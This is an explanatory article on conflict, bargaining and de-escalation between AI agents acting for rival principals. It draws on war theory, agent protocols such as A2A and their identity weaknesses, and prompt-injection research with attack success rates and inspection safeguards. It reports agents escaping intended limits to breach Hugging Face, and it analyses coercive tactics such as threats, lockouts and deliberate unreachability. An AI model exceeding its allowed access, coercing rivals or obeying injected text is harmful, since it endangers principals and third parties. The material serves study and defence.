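# Communication and de-escalation between hostile AI systems

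## Why AI systems come into conflict and what communication could change

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running programs, placing orders or sending messages. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task. When two agents work in the same place for different principals, their tasks may clash. Each must then decide whether to fight, talk or wait, without being able to see the other's aims. Researchers who study communication and de-escalation between hostile AI systems ask how such agents can reach each other, what makes their messages credible, and how they can limit or end a fight. Much of the theory comes from research on war between states.

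AI systems can come into conflict in several settings. In shared computer systems, agents may edit the same code or administer the same machine, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments of this kind. In markets, agents set prices and trade against each other, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some already handle million-dollar assets. In cyber operations, agents have broken into real systems. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. If a defender also used agents, the two sides' AI systems would be fighting each other. In military systems, companies such as Palantir have built planning tools on language models, and command systems that recommend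 or make decisions could accidentally escalate a crisis.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in each other's way, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate where they should compete, as sellers in a market should. They use "conflict" for cases where agents with partly opposed aims reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Making each agent faithful to its principal does not remove the problem, because the agents inherit any dispute between their principals.

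### The bargaining range

Wars destroy lives and resources, and both sides know this before they start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) took as his central puzzle why two rational opponents who can roughly foresee the outcome of a fight do not divide what is at stake accordingly in advance and avoid the losses. An explanation has to show why they miss a deal that both would prefer. Showing that one side expects to gain more than it loses by fighting is not enough.

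Suppose agents A and B both want a week of computing time on a shared cluster, and the whole week is worth 1 to each. If they fight, by killing each other's jobs and trying to lock each other out, A wins the whole week with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Each also loses 0.1 in work because of the fight. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the week. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the losses from fighting are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both prefer a deal that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Fearon called this interval the bargaining range. It exists because fighting is wasteful, and its width is the combined loss, c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

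The result requires a true probability of victory, opponents who do not enjoy gambling, and a prize they can divide. Fearon allowed that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he thought such prizes were rare because rivals can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. Powell (2006) argued that even when a prize is indivisible, there are still settlements both sides prefer to fighting. For example, if two agents need the same network port and one has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight for it, they can draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage.

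A more serious worry for software is that the formula counts harm only as much as the fighters themselves care about it. Fearon deliberately set aside wars whose leaders leave the suffering to others. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, raised the same point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities: a conflict that is costly to people may not be costly to the machines. If A and B give no weight to the outage that their principals and customers suffer, c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> shrink towards zero, and so does the range of deals both would accept.

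### Private information

Suppose now that B has found a security flaw that A doesn't know about, and so puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. B will accept no less than 0.7 of the week. A still puts its own chance at 0.6 and will accept no less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both.

Fearon argued that fully rational opponents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement about strength must come from something that only one side knows. Both could gain by sharing that information, but each also wants the larger share of what is in dispute. B has a reason to exaggerate its strength whether or not it has found a flaw in A, so A has reason to doubt its claim. If B proves the claim by revealing the flaw, A can patch it. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of winning at about even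 if Japan attacked at once, while Russian leaders were confident of victory. Japan could not correct them, because Russia would not have believed claims about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing its plans would have spoiled them.

Two opponents who agree on their relative strength can still end up fighting if one does not know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose B's cost is either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. B will accept A taking up to 0.7 of the week if its cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if its cost is 0.3. If A demands 0.7, it gets 0.7 for certain. If A demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 when B's cost is high, but a fight worth 0.5 to A when B's cost is low. The larger demand is better for A on average if A thinks the high cost is more likely than not. A can therefore reason correctly and still end up in a fight, because B's cost may turn out to be low.

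A cannot learn how much B would lose by fighting just by asking. Fearon added a step to his model in which B could make any announcement it liked, without penalty, before A chose its demand. If a particular announcement led A to demand less, B would make it however much it stood to lose, so A would learn nothing from it and would demand the same as before. In July 1914 German leaders received plain warnings that Russia would fight for Serbia, but the German secretary of state had dismissed them in advance as "blustering". The result changes if B must give something up to make an announcement, or if the two sides will meet so often that a reputation is worth protecting. AI agents mostly lack the second remedy because, as Anthropic observed, they arrive with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them.

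### Promises that neither side can trust

Even opponents with no secrets may fail to settle, because one of them would have a reason to break the deal later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate later.

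A large enough advantage in striking first can destroy the bargaining range. In this example, A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and a fight again takes 0.1 from each agent, whoever wins. To hold back, A must get more than 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 of the week. B wins with probability 0.55 when it attacks first, so it must get more than 0.45, which leaves A less than 0.55. No split meets both conditions, although both agents would still prefer a 60–40 split to a fight in which neither had the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubted that states often face this problem in its pure form and thought that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range. However, an AI agent with administrator rights can lock out a rival with one command, which puts it closer to the gunslingers' position than most armies are.

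An expected shift in power can cause conflict in a similar way. Suppose the cluster is at stake every week, with this week worth 1 and each later week worth nine tenths of the week before, so that the whole future is worth 10. B would win a fight today with probability 0.6, but A's principal is about to install a stronger model, which will permanently lower B's chance to 0.2. B loses 1 by fighting, even if it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole of this week, worth 1. From next week on, A will offer B only what B could get by fighting from its weaker position, which is 0.1 a week, or 0.9 in total at today's value. Waiting is worth at most 1.9, so B attacks. A would willingly promise to keep its demands modest after the upgrade, but nothing would hold it to that promise. As Fearon stressed, B attacks because it fears the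 peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

Powell attributed a wider range of bargaining failures to large, rapid shifts of this kind. Goldstein (2025) applied the bargaining model to a war between humanity and AI, and also pointed to failures of information and commitment. How far the theory applies to two AI agents depends on the setting. A human administrator can police agents on one company's server, if the administrator notices the conflict in time, but nobody can police the military systems of rival states.

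### The security dilemma

In Fearon's account, the opponents understand each other's motives, or at least reason correctly about them. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, studied how fear can make two sides hostile even when both would be content with things as they are. He defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. The same problem can arise in software. For example, A might install a watchdog program that kills any process interfering with its jobs. A means it as protection, but B sees a program that kills processes.

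Jervis used two standard games to separate fear from greed. The table gives A's ranking of the four outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst); B's ranking mirrors it. "Arms" means any step that would give an advantage in a fight.

| A | B | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Arms | Holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Arms | Arms | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back | Arms | 4 | 4 |

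In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, A does better by arming, whether or not B arms. In the Stag Hunt, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both, so A arms only if it doubts B. How much doubt it takes depends on how bad it is for A to hold back while B arms. If the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to A, from best to worst, A should hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the worst outcome is worth −8 instead of 1, A needs to be about 91 per cent sure that B will hold back. This supports Jervis's judgement that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. States that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what the other side does before arming, and so can an agent with good backups.

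A spiral can then start without any hostile intent. Jervis traced it to two linked failures of empathy. A knows that its watchdog is defensive and assumes that B knows it too. When B responds by adding its own protections, A concludes that B must be planning an attack, because an innocent B would have nothing to fear. A adds more defences, and B reasons about them in the same way. Jervis's example is a 1949 Senate hearing in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said of any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". AI agents made the same inference in Anthropic's experiment on a shared server, where agents with incompatible instructions quickly took each other for saboteurs, though some later made a truce.

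Fearon did not think this adequately explained war. He argued that if both sides truly prefer mutual restraint, they have only a coordination problem, and it is implausible that two governments could not solve it by talking. Jervis was less confident that talking would help, because a player who voices suspicion gives the other a reason to expect betrayal. Fearon's objection is stronger for governments with embassies than for two programs that have never exchanged a message and may have no evidence that the other exists.

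### Threats, promises and the intensity of a fight

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. A deters B if B leaves A's files alone because A has warned that it will revoke B's access for deleting them. Compellence means making the other side change something it is already doing. If B has seized the cluster's graphics processors, A might compel B to release them by slowing B's network connection until it does. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) takes this distinction from the strategist Thomas Schelling and adds that it reflects Western thinking, whereas Russian strategists see deterrence as a continuum that extends into the use of force.

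Both kinds of threat need an assurance, a promise not to carry out the harm if the other side complies. A's warning works only if B believes it will keep its access as long as it leaves the files alone. If B expects to lose access anyway, it may as well delete them. Lonergan points out that automation can strengthen the threat but weaken the assurance. A script that revokes access within milliseconds makes the threat more believable, but if nobody can stop the script once it starts, the assurance loses its value.

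Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, as when B pauses A's jobs, A deletes B's account, and B then attacks A's backups on another machine. De-escalation is a reduction in intensity or scope, with or without a concession on the matter in dispute. If A and B both stop killing each other's jobs while each still claims the whole week, they have de-escalated without resolving the dispute.

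### What talking can repair

Communication helps most when the conflict comes from a mistake. If A tells B what its watchdog does and which processes it will never touch, B may see that it needs no countermeasure. Communication also helps when the two want compatible things and only need to settle on the same option. Hammond and colleagues note that among agents with identical preferences, one can announce its plan and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. Jervis recommended inspection and splitting a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct and loses little if the other cheats. Two agents could hand over the cluster hour by hour instead of week by week, but they would need to communicate to arrange it.

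Communication cannot remove a real conflict of aims. A and B may agree on a split between 0.5 and 0.7, but within that range every extra hour for one is an hour lost to the other, and a message alone cannot make either keep the agreement. Openness is also risky because, as Jervis warned, a side that shows how much it needs cooperation invites the other to threaten to withdraw it.

Words alone also cannot expose an enemy that gains by lying, because such an enemy will send the same messages as a frightened but peaceful one. Jervis saw British policy before the Second World War as a case of mistaking a hostile state for a peaceful one. Many in Britain blamed the First World War on misunderstanding, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but Hitler's Germany took advantage of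 it.

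## Reaching an unknown or silent counterpart

Before agent A can offer agent B a share of the computing cluster, it has to reach B. A must notice that another agent exists, leave a message where B will look, write it in a form B can read, find out who B is, and get some kind of reply. A can fail at any of these steps, and the failure is easy to mistake for hostility. If B never finds A's offer, it will keep killing A's jobs, just as it would if it had read the offer and refused.

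### Noticing another agent

A usually knows B only through side effects, such as killed jobs, changed files and full memory. A faulty script or a human administrator can also cause all of these. If A has permission to read the system logs, it can look up which account killed the job. If every program on the machine runs under one account, A has to experiment instead, for example by restarting the job under another name on another machine. A script that kills any job above a memory limit will apply the same rule wherever the job runs, while an agent trying to get the processors is more likely to go looking for the job.

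If agent A mistakes agent B for a bug, A will keep restarting its own jobs, and B may see that as stubborn resistance. If A instead mistakes a bug for a hostile agent, it will build defences against an opponent that doesn't exist, and a third agent may find those defences threatening.

### Choosing a place to leave a message

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes agents interacting through direct channels or by changing an environment they share. Without a direct channel, A can leave a text file in a folder B uses, write a line to a shared log, or put its message in a commit message, the note that accompanies a change to shared code. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents improvised such a channel that year by saving notes for one another as files. OpenAI found that agents that came across such notes sometimes inferred that others were present.

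Those agents came from one developer and were not in conflict. A has less reason to expect B to search the same places, so it should write where B has to read anyway. If B loads its settings from a particular file, it is more likely to see a comment in that file than a new file in an empty folder. This can still fail if the software around B strips out comments or shows B only the last hundred lines of a log, or if B's run has ended and its successor has no memory of the dispute.

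In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described asking a small, informal sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they could not talk and had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked people to name heads or tails, hoping to match a partner's answer, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Such an answer is called a focal point. Each person picks it because each expects the other to expect it. Focal points depend on shared background. Schelling's sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, and trains from there to New York arrive at Grand Central.

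Two agents might similarly settle on the top of the disputed file as the place to make contact, or on midnight in universal time as the moment. Language models trained on much the same text share many conventions, which should help them make the same choice. However, an outsider can predict the obvious place as easily as B can, and may plant a false message there.

Focal points can also suggest terms. Schelling observed that enemies in a war can arrive at "no gas" as a limit without talking, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Similarly, "never touch backups" is easier to settle on without talking than "delete few backups". But the obvious term may not be attractive. In the first example of the previous section, A expected to get 0.5 of the week by fighting, so an even split would give it no more than that.

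### What the Agent2Agent protocol assumes

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a standard channel for agents that belong to different organisations. Google launched it in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took it over that June. The Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, has been its home since August 2026 and reports that more than 150 organisations support it (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still list 1.0.0 for a software release dated 2 November 2026.

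An A2A agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed path on its web domain. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the card as a file containing the agent's identity, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. The recipient either answers directly or opens a task, which can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A rejection would be useful to A because it shows that B received the request and turned it down.

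The protocol was designed for agents that want to work together. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gave its aims as helping agents discover each other's capabilities and manage "collaborative tasks". A could offer a truce in a message, since messages can hold free text, but A2A defines no way to express a threat, a concession or a ceasefire. B must also have published a card, but a process on somebody's cluster may have no web domain, and an intruder has good reason not to advertise itself. In the second part of the same guide, Ghumare notes that there is no standard registry, so A would already need to know B's domain.

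The card is also weak evidence of who B is. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) turned the written specification into a formal model and found eleven attacks open to participants who follow every rule and turn on every optional safeguard. An agent writes its own card, nobody has to vouch for the contents, and every later step relies on them. An agent can therefore advertise skills it lacks and receive confidential work because of those claims.

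Lotfi and colleagues also found that the protocol does not pass identity along a chain of delegation. If A asks an intermediary C to carry a peace offer to B, B can check C's login but cannot tell from the protocol that the offer came from A.

Owners can sign their cards, which the Agentic AI Foundation presents as "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare is more cautious, saying that a valid signature shows nobody has altered the card since the key holder signed it, but that the reader must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. This caution matters more between enemies, because a hostile agent can also sign its own card.

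### Older languages for agents

Earlier researchers tried to standardise what messages mean as well as how they travel. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin and colleagues, 1994) described the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message has a label for the kind of act it performs, such as "tell", "ask-if" or "achieve", and identifies the sender, the receiver and the language of its content. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body founded in 1996, followed with its own language, FIPA-ACL. Its acts included "propose", "refuse" and "not-understood". An agent that sends either of the last two leaves the other side with much less to guess.

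FIPA defined these acts by the sender's state of mind. To "inform" B that the watchdog is off, A must believe that it is off, want B to believe it, and not think that B already has a view on the matter. Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody outside an agent can check these conditions. B can check whether the watchdog is running, but this doesn't show whether A complied, since A could have sincerely believed a false message or disbelieved a true one.

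Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When A tells B that the watchdog is off, A commits to that being true, and anyone with the message record and access to the machine can determine whether A broke that commitment. This makes breaches detectable, but it does not provide anyone to punish them.

Agents need a formal vocabulary much less now that language models can read ordinary prose. Singh's objection still applies to these models, because an opponent can't inspect the beliefs behind a paragraph of prose any more easily than those behind a FIPA message.

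### Reaching an agent without a common language

A and B may still be able to communicate even if they share neither a protocol nor a vocabulary. Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan proved a result of this kind in *Universal Semantic Communication* (2008). They asked whether one party can get what it wants from the other, leaving aside whether the two understand each other.

In their model Alice, who has limited computing power, wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, and the more powerful Bob can work it out. Alice knows nothing about Bob's language. She assumes only that he is helpful, in a precise sense: some efficient way of talking to him gets the right answers, whatever anyone has said to him before. Alice then proceeds by trial and error:

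1. She lists all possible short programs, each of which is one way of translating between her and Bob.
2. She tries each program for a limited time, and raises the limit as she works through the list.
3. With each program she asks Bob for a proof as well as an answer. The proof is interactive: Alice sends random challenges, and a false claim has almost no chance of surviving them.
4. She stops at the first answer whose proof holds up.

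A wrong translation produces nonsense, which fails the challenges, so Alice has only a tiny probability of mistaking it for success. Juba and Sudan proved that one such Alice succeeds with every helpful Bob, for all questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the question, however long it takes. Interactive proofs exist for exactly this class.

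The search can be very slow because the number of programs to try doubles with each extra bit of length. If Bob responds only to people who open with a 20-bit password, Alice may need about a million attempts, or twelve days at one per second. Juba and Sudan showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method avoids this kind of slowdown in general.

Alice can do all this only because she can tell when she has succeeded. If she could not check Bob's answers, a wrong translation might give her a confident but false answer, and she would not know whether to stop or go on. Juba and Sudan proved that the guarantee cannot extend to questions outside PSPACE. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2012) extends the approach to other goals but still requires feedback that indicates success only when the sender has succeeded.

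A could apply the method to a goal such as an hour without killed jobs. It would try one signal after another until B stopped killing jobs, then withdraw the last signal to check whether that signal was the reason B stopped. A cannot use the method to obtain a promise, because it cannot check in advance that B will still hold back next week. The method also depends on B being helpful, and it assumes that a failed attempt never spoils a later one. That assumption would fail if a hostile B blocked A after three strange messages or mistook a stream of gibberish for an attack, as it might.

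### Finding out whose agent it is

Once A can reach B, A still needs to know whether B is the same agent as yesterday and who can order B to stop. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that others could look up, partly because nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguished such an identifier from identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them.

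An identifier would let A keep a record of how B behaves, which would give B a reputation to protect. Binding B to its principal would help more when B will not talk, because A's principal could then contact B's principal. However, a malicious agent can omit its identifier or use somebody else's. A could infer little from a missing identifier until most honest agents carried one.

OpenAI's agents carried no identifier when they attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had entered part of the company's infrastructure. The company did not know which model the agents used, or whether it was a company's hosted model or a freely downloadable one, so it had no developer to call. It reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic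 specialists.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch the day after the disclosure without realising what connected them. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to look into odd activity on its own research systems, which it did not yet link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and warned Hugging Face.

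Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The agents were tied to their owner only when the two sets of records were compared. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity by the time the two security teams connected.

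Identifiers might not have shortened those five days. OpenAI meant these agents to have no internet access, so it had little reason to give them an identifier that outsiders could read. The server name was a clue, but an attacker can plant such a name to frame someone else. A contact at each large AI developer could have helped Hugging Face by comparing its evidence with the developer's own logs, much as a hotline between states lets one government ask another about an incident.

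### What silence can mean

B may not answer even if A has done everything right. The message may never have arrived, or the software around B may have filtered it out. B may not be built to answer, if its only outputs are orders to buy or sell. Its principal may have forbidden it to talk to unknown parties. Or B may gain by not listening. The table lists what A might observe in each case and what it could try next.

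| Why B is silent | What A may observe | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot hear | Nobody has opened the file | Another channel, or B's principal |
| It is not built to answer | B opens the file, and its conduct may change | An offer B can accept by acting |
| Its principal forbids it to answer | B opens the file but replies on no subject | B's principal |
| It gains by not listening | B closes channels once threats begin | An act B will notice without reading |

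B can accept some offers by acting, such as "If you leave this port free from noon until ten past, I will release the files I have locked." B then needs neither permission nor the means to write back.

A can infer little from silence alone about which case it is in. Suppose A initially assigns a probability of 50 percent to B being willing to correspond, 20 percent to B being unable to hear, and 10 percent each to B being not built to answer, forbidden to answer, or avoiding A. Suppose also that a willing B is too busy to reply one time in five. If no reply comes, the probability that B is avoiding A rises from 10 to about 17 percent. If A can also see that B opened the message, A can rule out that B is unable to hear, and the probability of avoidance rises to 25 percent. B is still three times as likely to be silent for some other reason.

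B's silence counts more against it when A knows that B could speak and would gain by doing so. Suppose B can prove, without giving anything up, how well it has backed up its work, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every level equally likely, and wants A to think the level is high. If A assumes that a silent agent is average, at 0.5, every agent above 0.5 will prove its level. The silent agents then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 prove theirs too, and this continues until only the worst stay silent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses this kind of unravelling.

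Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that the unravelling stops short if some parties may have nothing they can disclose. In this example, if a fraction q of agents cannot speak, the unravelling stops at √q / (1 + √q). A should therefore put a silent agent at about 0.41, not far below average, when half cannot speak, and at 0.24 when only a tenth cannot. So if many principals forbid their agents to answer, agents with something to hide can also stay silent with less suspicion.

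Some silences are deliberately hard to interpret. Ghumare explains that under A2A's security rules, an agent should give the same response whether a task does not exist or the caller has no right to see it. Otherwise, a stranger could map out another agent's work by asking about one task after another. The rule is sensible, but it also prevents an honest caller from knowing whether the task does not exist or the caller lacks permission to see it.

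### The advantage of being unreachable

Schelling argued that a threat works only by changing what the other side expects, so it fails against someone who cannot receive it. He added that mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand the threat, or too weak to impose its will on those it represents. Many agents have this second weakness. B may understand A's warning but have no authority to drop the task its principal gave it, in which case A has to warn the principal.

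A system can therefore benefit from being unreachable. Suppose B would gain 0.3 by seizing the graphics processors, and A threatens to respond by cutting B's network connection. B would lose 0.5 from this and A would lose 0.2. If B hears the threat and believes it, B leaves the processors alone. If A knows that B cannot receive messages, A makes no threat, because it would not stop the seizure and carrying it out would only lose A a further 0.2. B then takes the processors. B loses this advantage if A does not know that B is unreachable. In that case A makes the threat and carries it out, and B ends up 0.2 worse off than if it had left the processors alone.

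Schelling's example was a couple arguing by telephone over where to meet for dinner. The wife wins by announcing where she is going and then hanging up, so her husband knows both her choice and that he can no longer change it. B could do the same by posting a notice that it has taken the processors and will read no further messages.

If B refuses to read A's messages in order to avoid threats, it also misses offers and assurances. B could use a filter that passes on offers and discards threats, but A can word almost any threat as an offer: "I will leave your network alone if you leave my processors alone." A can also make itself understood without words, for example by interrupting B's connection for one second, though B may mistake that for the start of an attack. Some agents refuse to read a rival's messages for a reason unrelated to bargaining. Hostile text can act on a language model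 as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

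## Reading messages from an enemy safely

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. If A opens a file that B left, the contents join the same sequence as the task from A's principal and the logs A has been reading. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to follow its principal rather than a stranger's file. The training produces a strong tendency to do so, but the model can still follow instructions in the file. A peace offer can therefore contain an attack that takes control of A before A has decided whether to accept.

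OpenAI separates direct attacks from indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. In an indirect attack, the instructions are in something the model reads through a tool, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. Instructions in a file from B would be an indirect attack.

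Reading messages safely is harder for an agent in truce talks than for most agents. An agent that summarises web pages can ignore every instruction in them, because its task doesn't require it to act on any. But an offer from B consists of requests, such as "stop locking my account", and A has to weigh them without automatically obeying them. If A forwards the message to other agents for advice, it may expose them too. Schroeder de Witt warns that such attacks can spread from one agent to the next.

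### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that none of the models "came out clean". The full results are in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan also used competitions of this kind to build a fixed test of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The attacks are designed to make an agent leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

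Anthropic published results on this test in September 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report that accompanies the model's release. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. With fifteen attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against the most robust model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most others.

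Results on known attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The table compares the two tests for three Claude models. "Inspection" means a separate safeguard checks incoming text before the model acts on it.

| Model | Known attacks, success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker, success per attempt | Trained attacker, with inspection |
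|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 57% | 13% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 87% | 34% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 91% | 18% |

Anthropic regards the trained attacker as a stress test, because real attackers seldom know their target's exact set-up and they risk detection with each attempt. B may have an advantage over most real attackers. If A runs on a publicly available model and B can identify it, B can practise on that model before sending A anything. On a shared server, B may also be able to read A's configuration.

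Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th. With independent attempts, the success rate would have passed 78.6 percent on the eighth. Attacks must therefore succeed quickly in some situations and fail many times in others. A can protect itself a little by limiting how many messages it reads from B, but this also leaves less room to negotiate.

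Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the model reads, were the more dangerous kind in OpenAI's tests. According to TechRepublic, they succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, compared with about 0.05 percent for direct attacks. Models are still improving, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. According to The Decoder, however, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve the problem.

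### Sources that lie

B can also mislead A with a message that contains no hidden instruction. Anthropic tested how well its models cope with this in its August 2026 study of groups of agents. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on four scripted scouts, who each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

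Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. The first averages all the reports. The second drops the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted them. Suppose the northern route actually allows 30 kilometres an hour and the southern route 40. Two honest scouts report 30 for the northern route and the liar reports 75. The average is 45, so the first rule picks the northern route. The second rule drops the 75 and correctly picks the southern route.

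Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, kept an accuracy of about 0.85 on the routing task even as the liar lied more often, while the less capable Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to the rule that identifies the liar.

An enemy could be harder to catch than this scout, which lied at a steady rate. B could report honestly until the one decision that matters. The second rule also needs two honest witnesses, and in many disputes A has no source except B. If B controls two of A's four sources, B can use them to contradict an honest one and get it excluded.

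Anthropic's other experiment tested the opposite weakness. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. For the group to choose correctly, an agent had to recognise that its own information mattered and share it, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus.

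Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85 percent of the time. Groups of other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. Four voters tossing coins would give the better option at least three votes 31 percent of the time, so most of these discussions achieved little or made things worse. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the agents could reason well enough.

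Making the agents more suspicious would help with the lying scout but worsen the hidden-profile result. In both experiments one agent contradicts the others, and suspicion alone doesn't help them tell whether that agent is lying or has new information. Suppose A receives 100 such messages, half of them false. If A believes 80 percent of them regardless of content, it accepts 40 lies and rejects 10 truths, for a total of 50 mistakes. If it believes only 30 percent, it accepts 15 lies and rejects 35 truths, which is also 50 mistakes. If A can instead check each claim with 90 percent accuracy, it makes only 10 mistakes.

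When B sincerely offers a truce, A has one message suggesting that B is not hostile and a log full of killed jobs suggesting that it is. A more suspicious A would be harder to trick with a false offer, but also more likely to keep fighting an opponent that wanted to stop.

### Inspecting messages before the agent acts

One defence is to have a separate system examine each message first. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that check incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction. A second system checks the actions the model tries to take and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both. When Fable 5.1 worked in a web browser without these safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded. With both safeguards on, none did, but the test did not include Gray Swan's trained attacker, and the attacks had been developed against an older model.

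Inspection on its own is weaker. It cut the trained attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 91 to 18 percent of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted the attacks better even without inspection, the success rate fell only from 19 to 16 percent.

A's principal could also use a second language model as the inspector. That model has to read B's text, so B can attack it too. The principal can limit the damage by allowing the inspector only to pass or hold messages. If B hijacks the inspector, it can get its message through to A but can't use the inspector to delete A's backups.

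Inspectors have particular trouble with peace offers, such as "Stop killing my processes and leave the account unlocked", because these offers, like injected instructions, are meant to change what the reader is doing. An inspector strict enough to stop most attacks may also block many sincere offers. If it blocks B's offer, B will not know why A never replied and may take the silence for a refusal.

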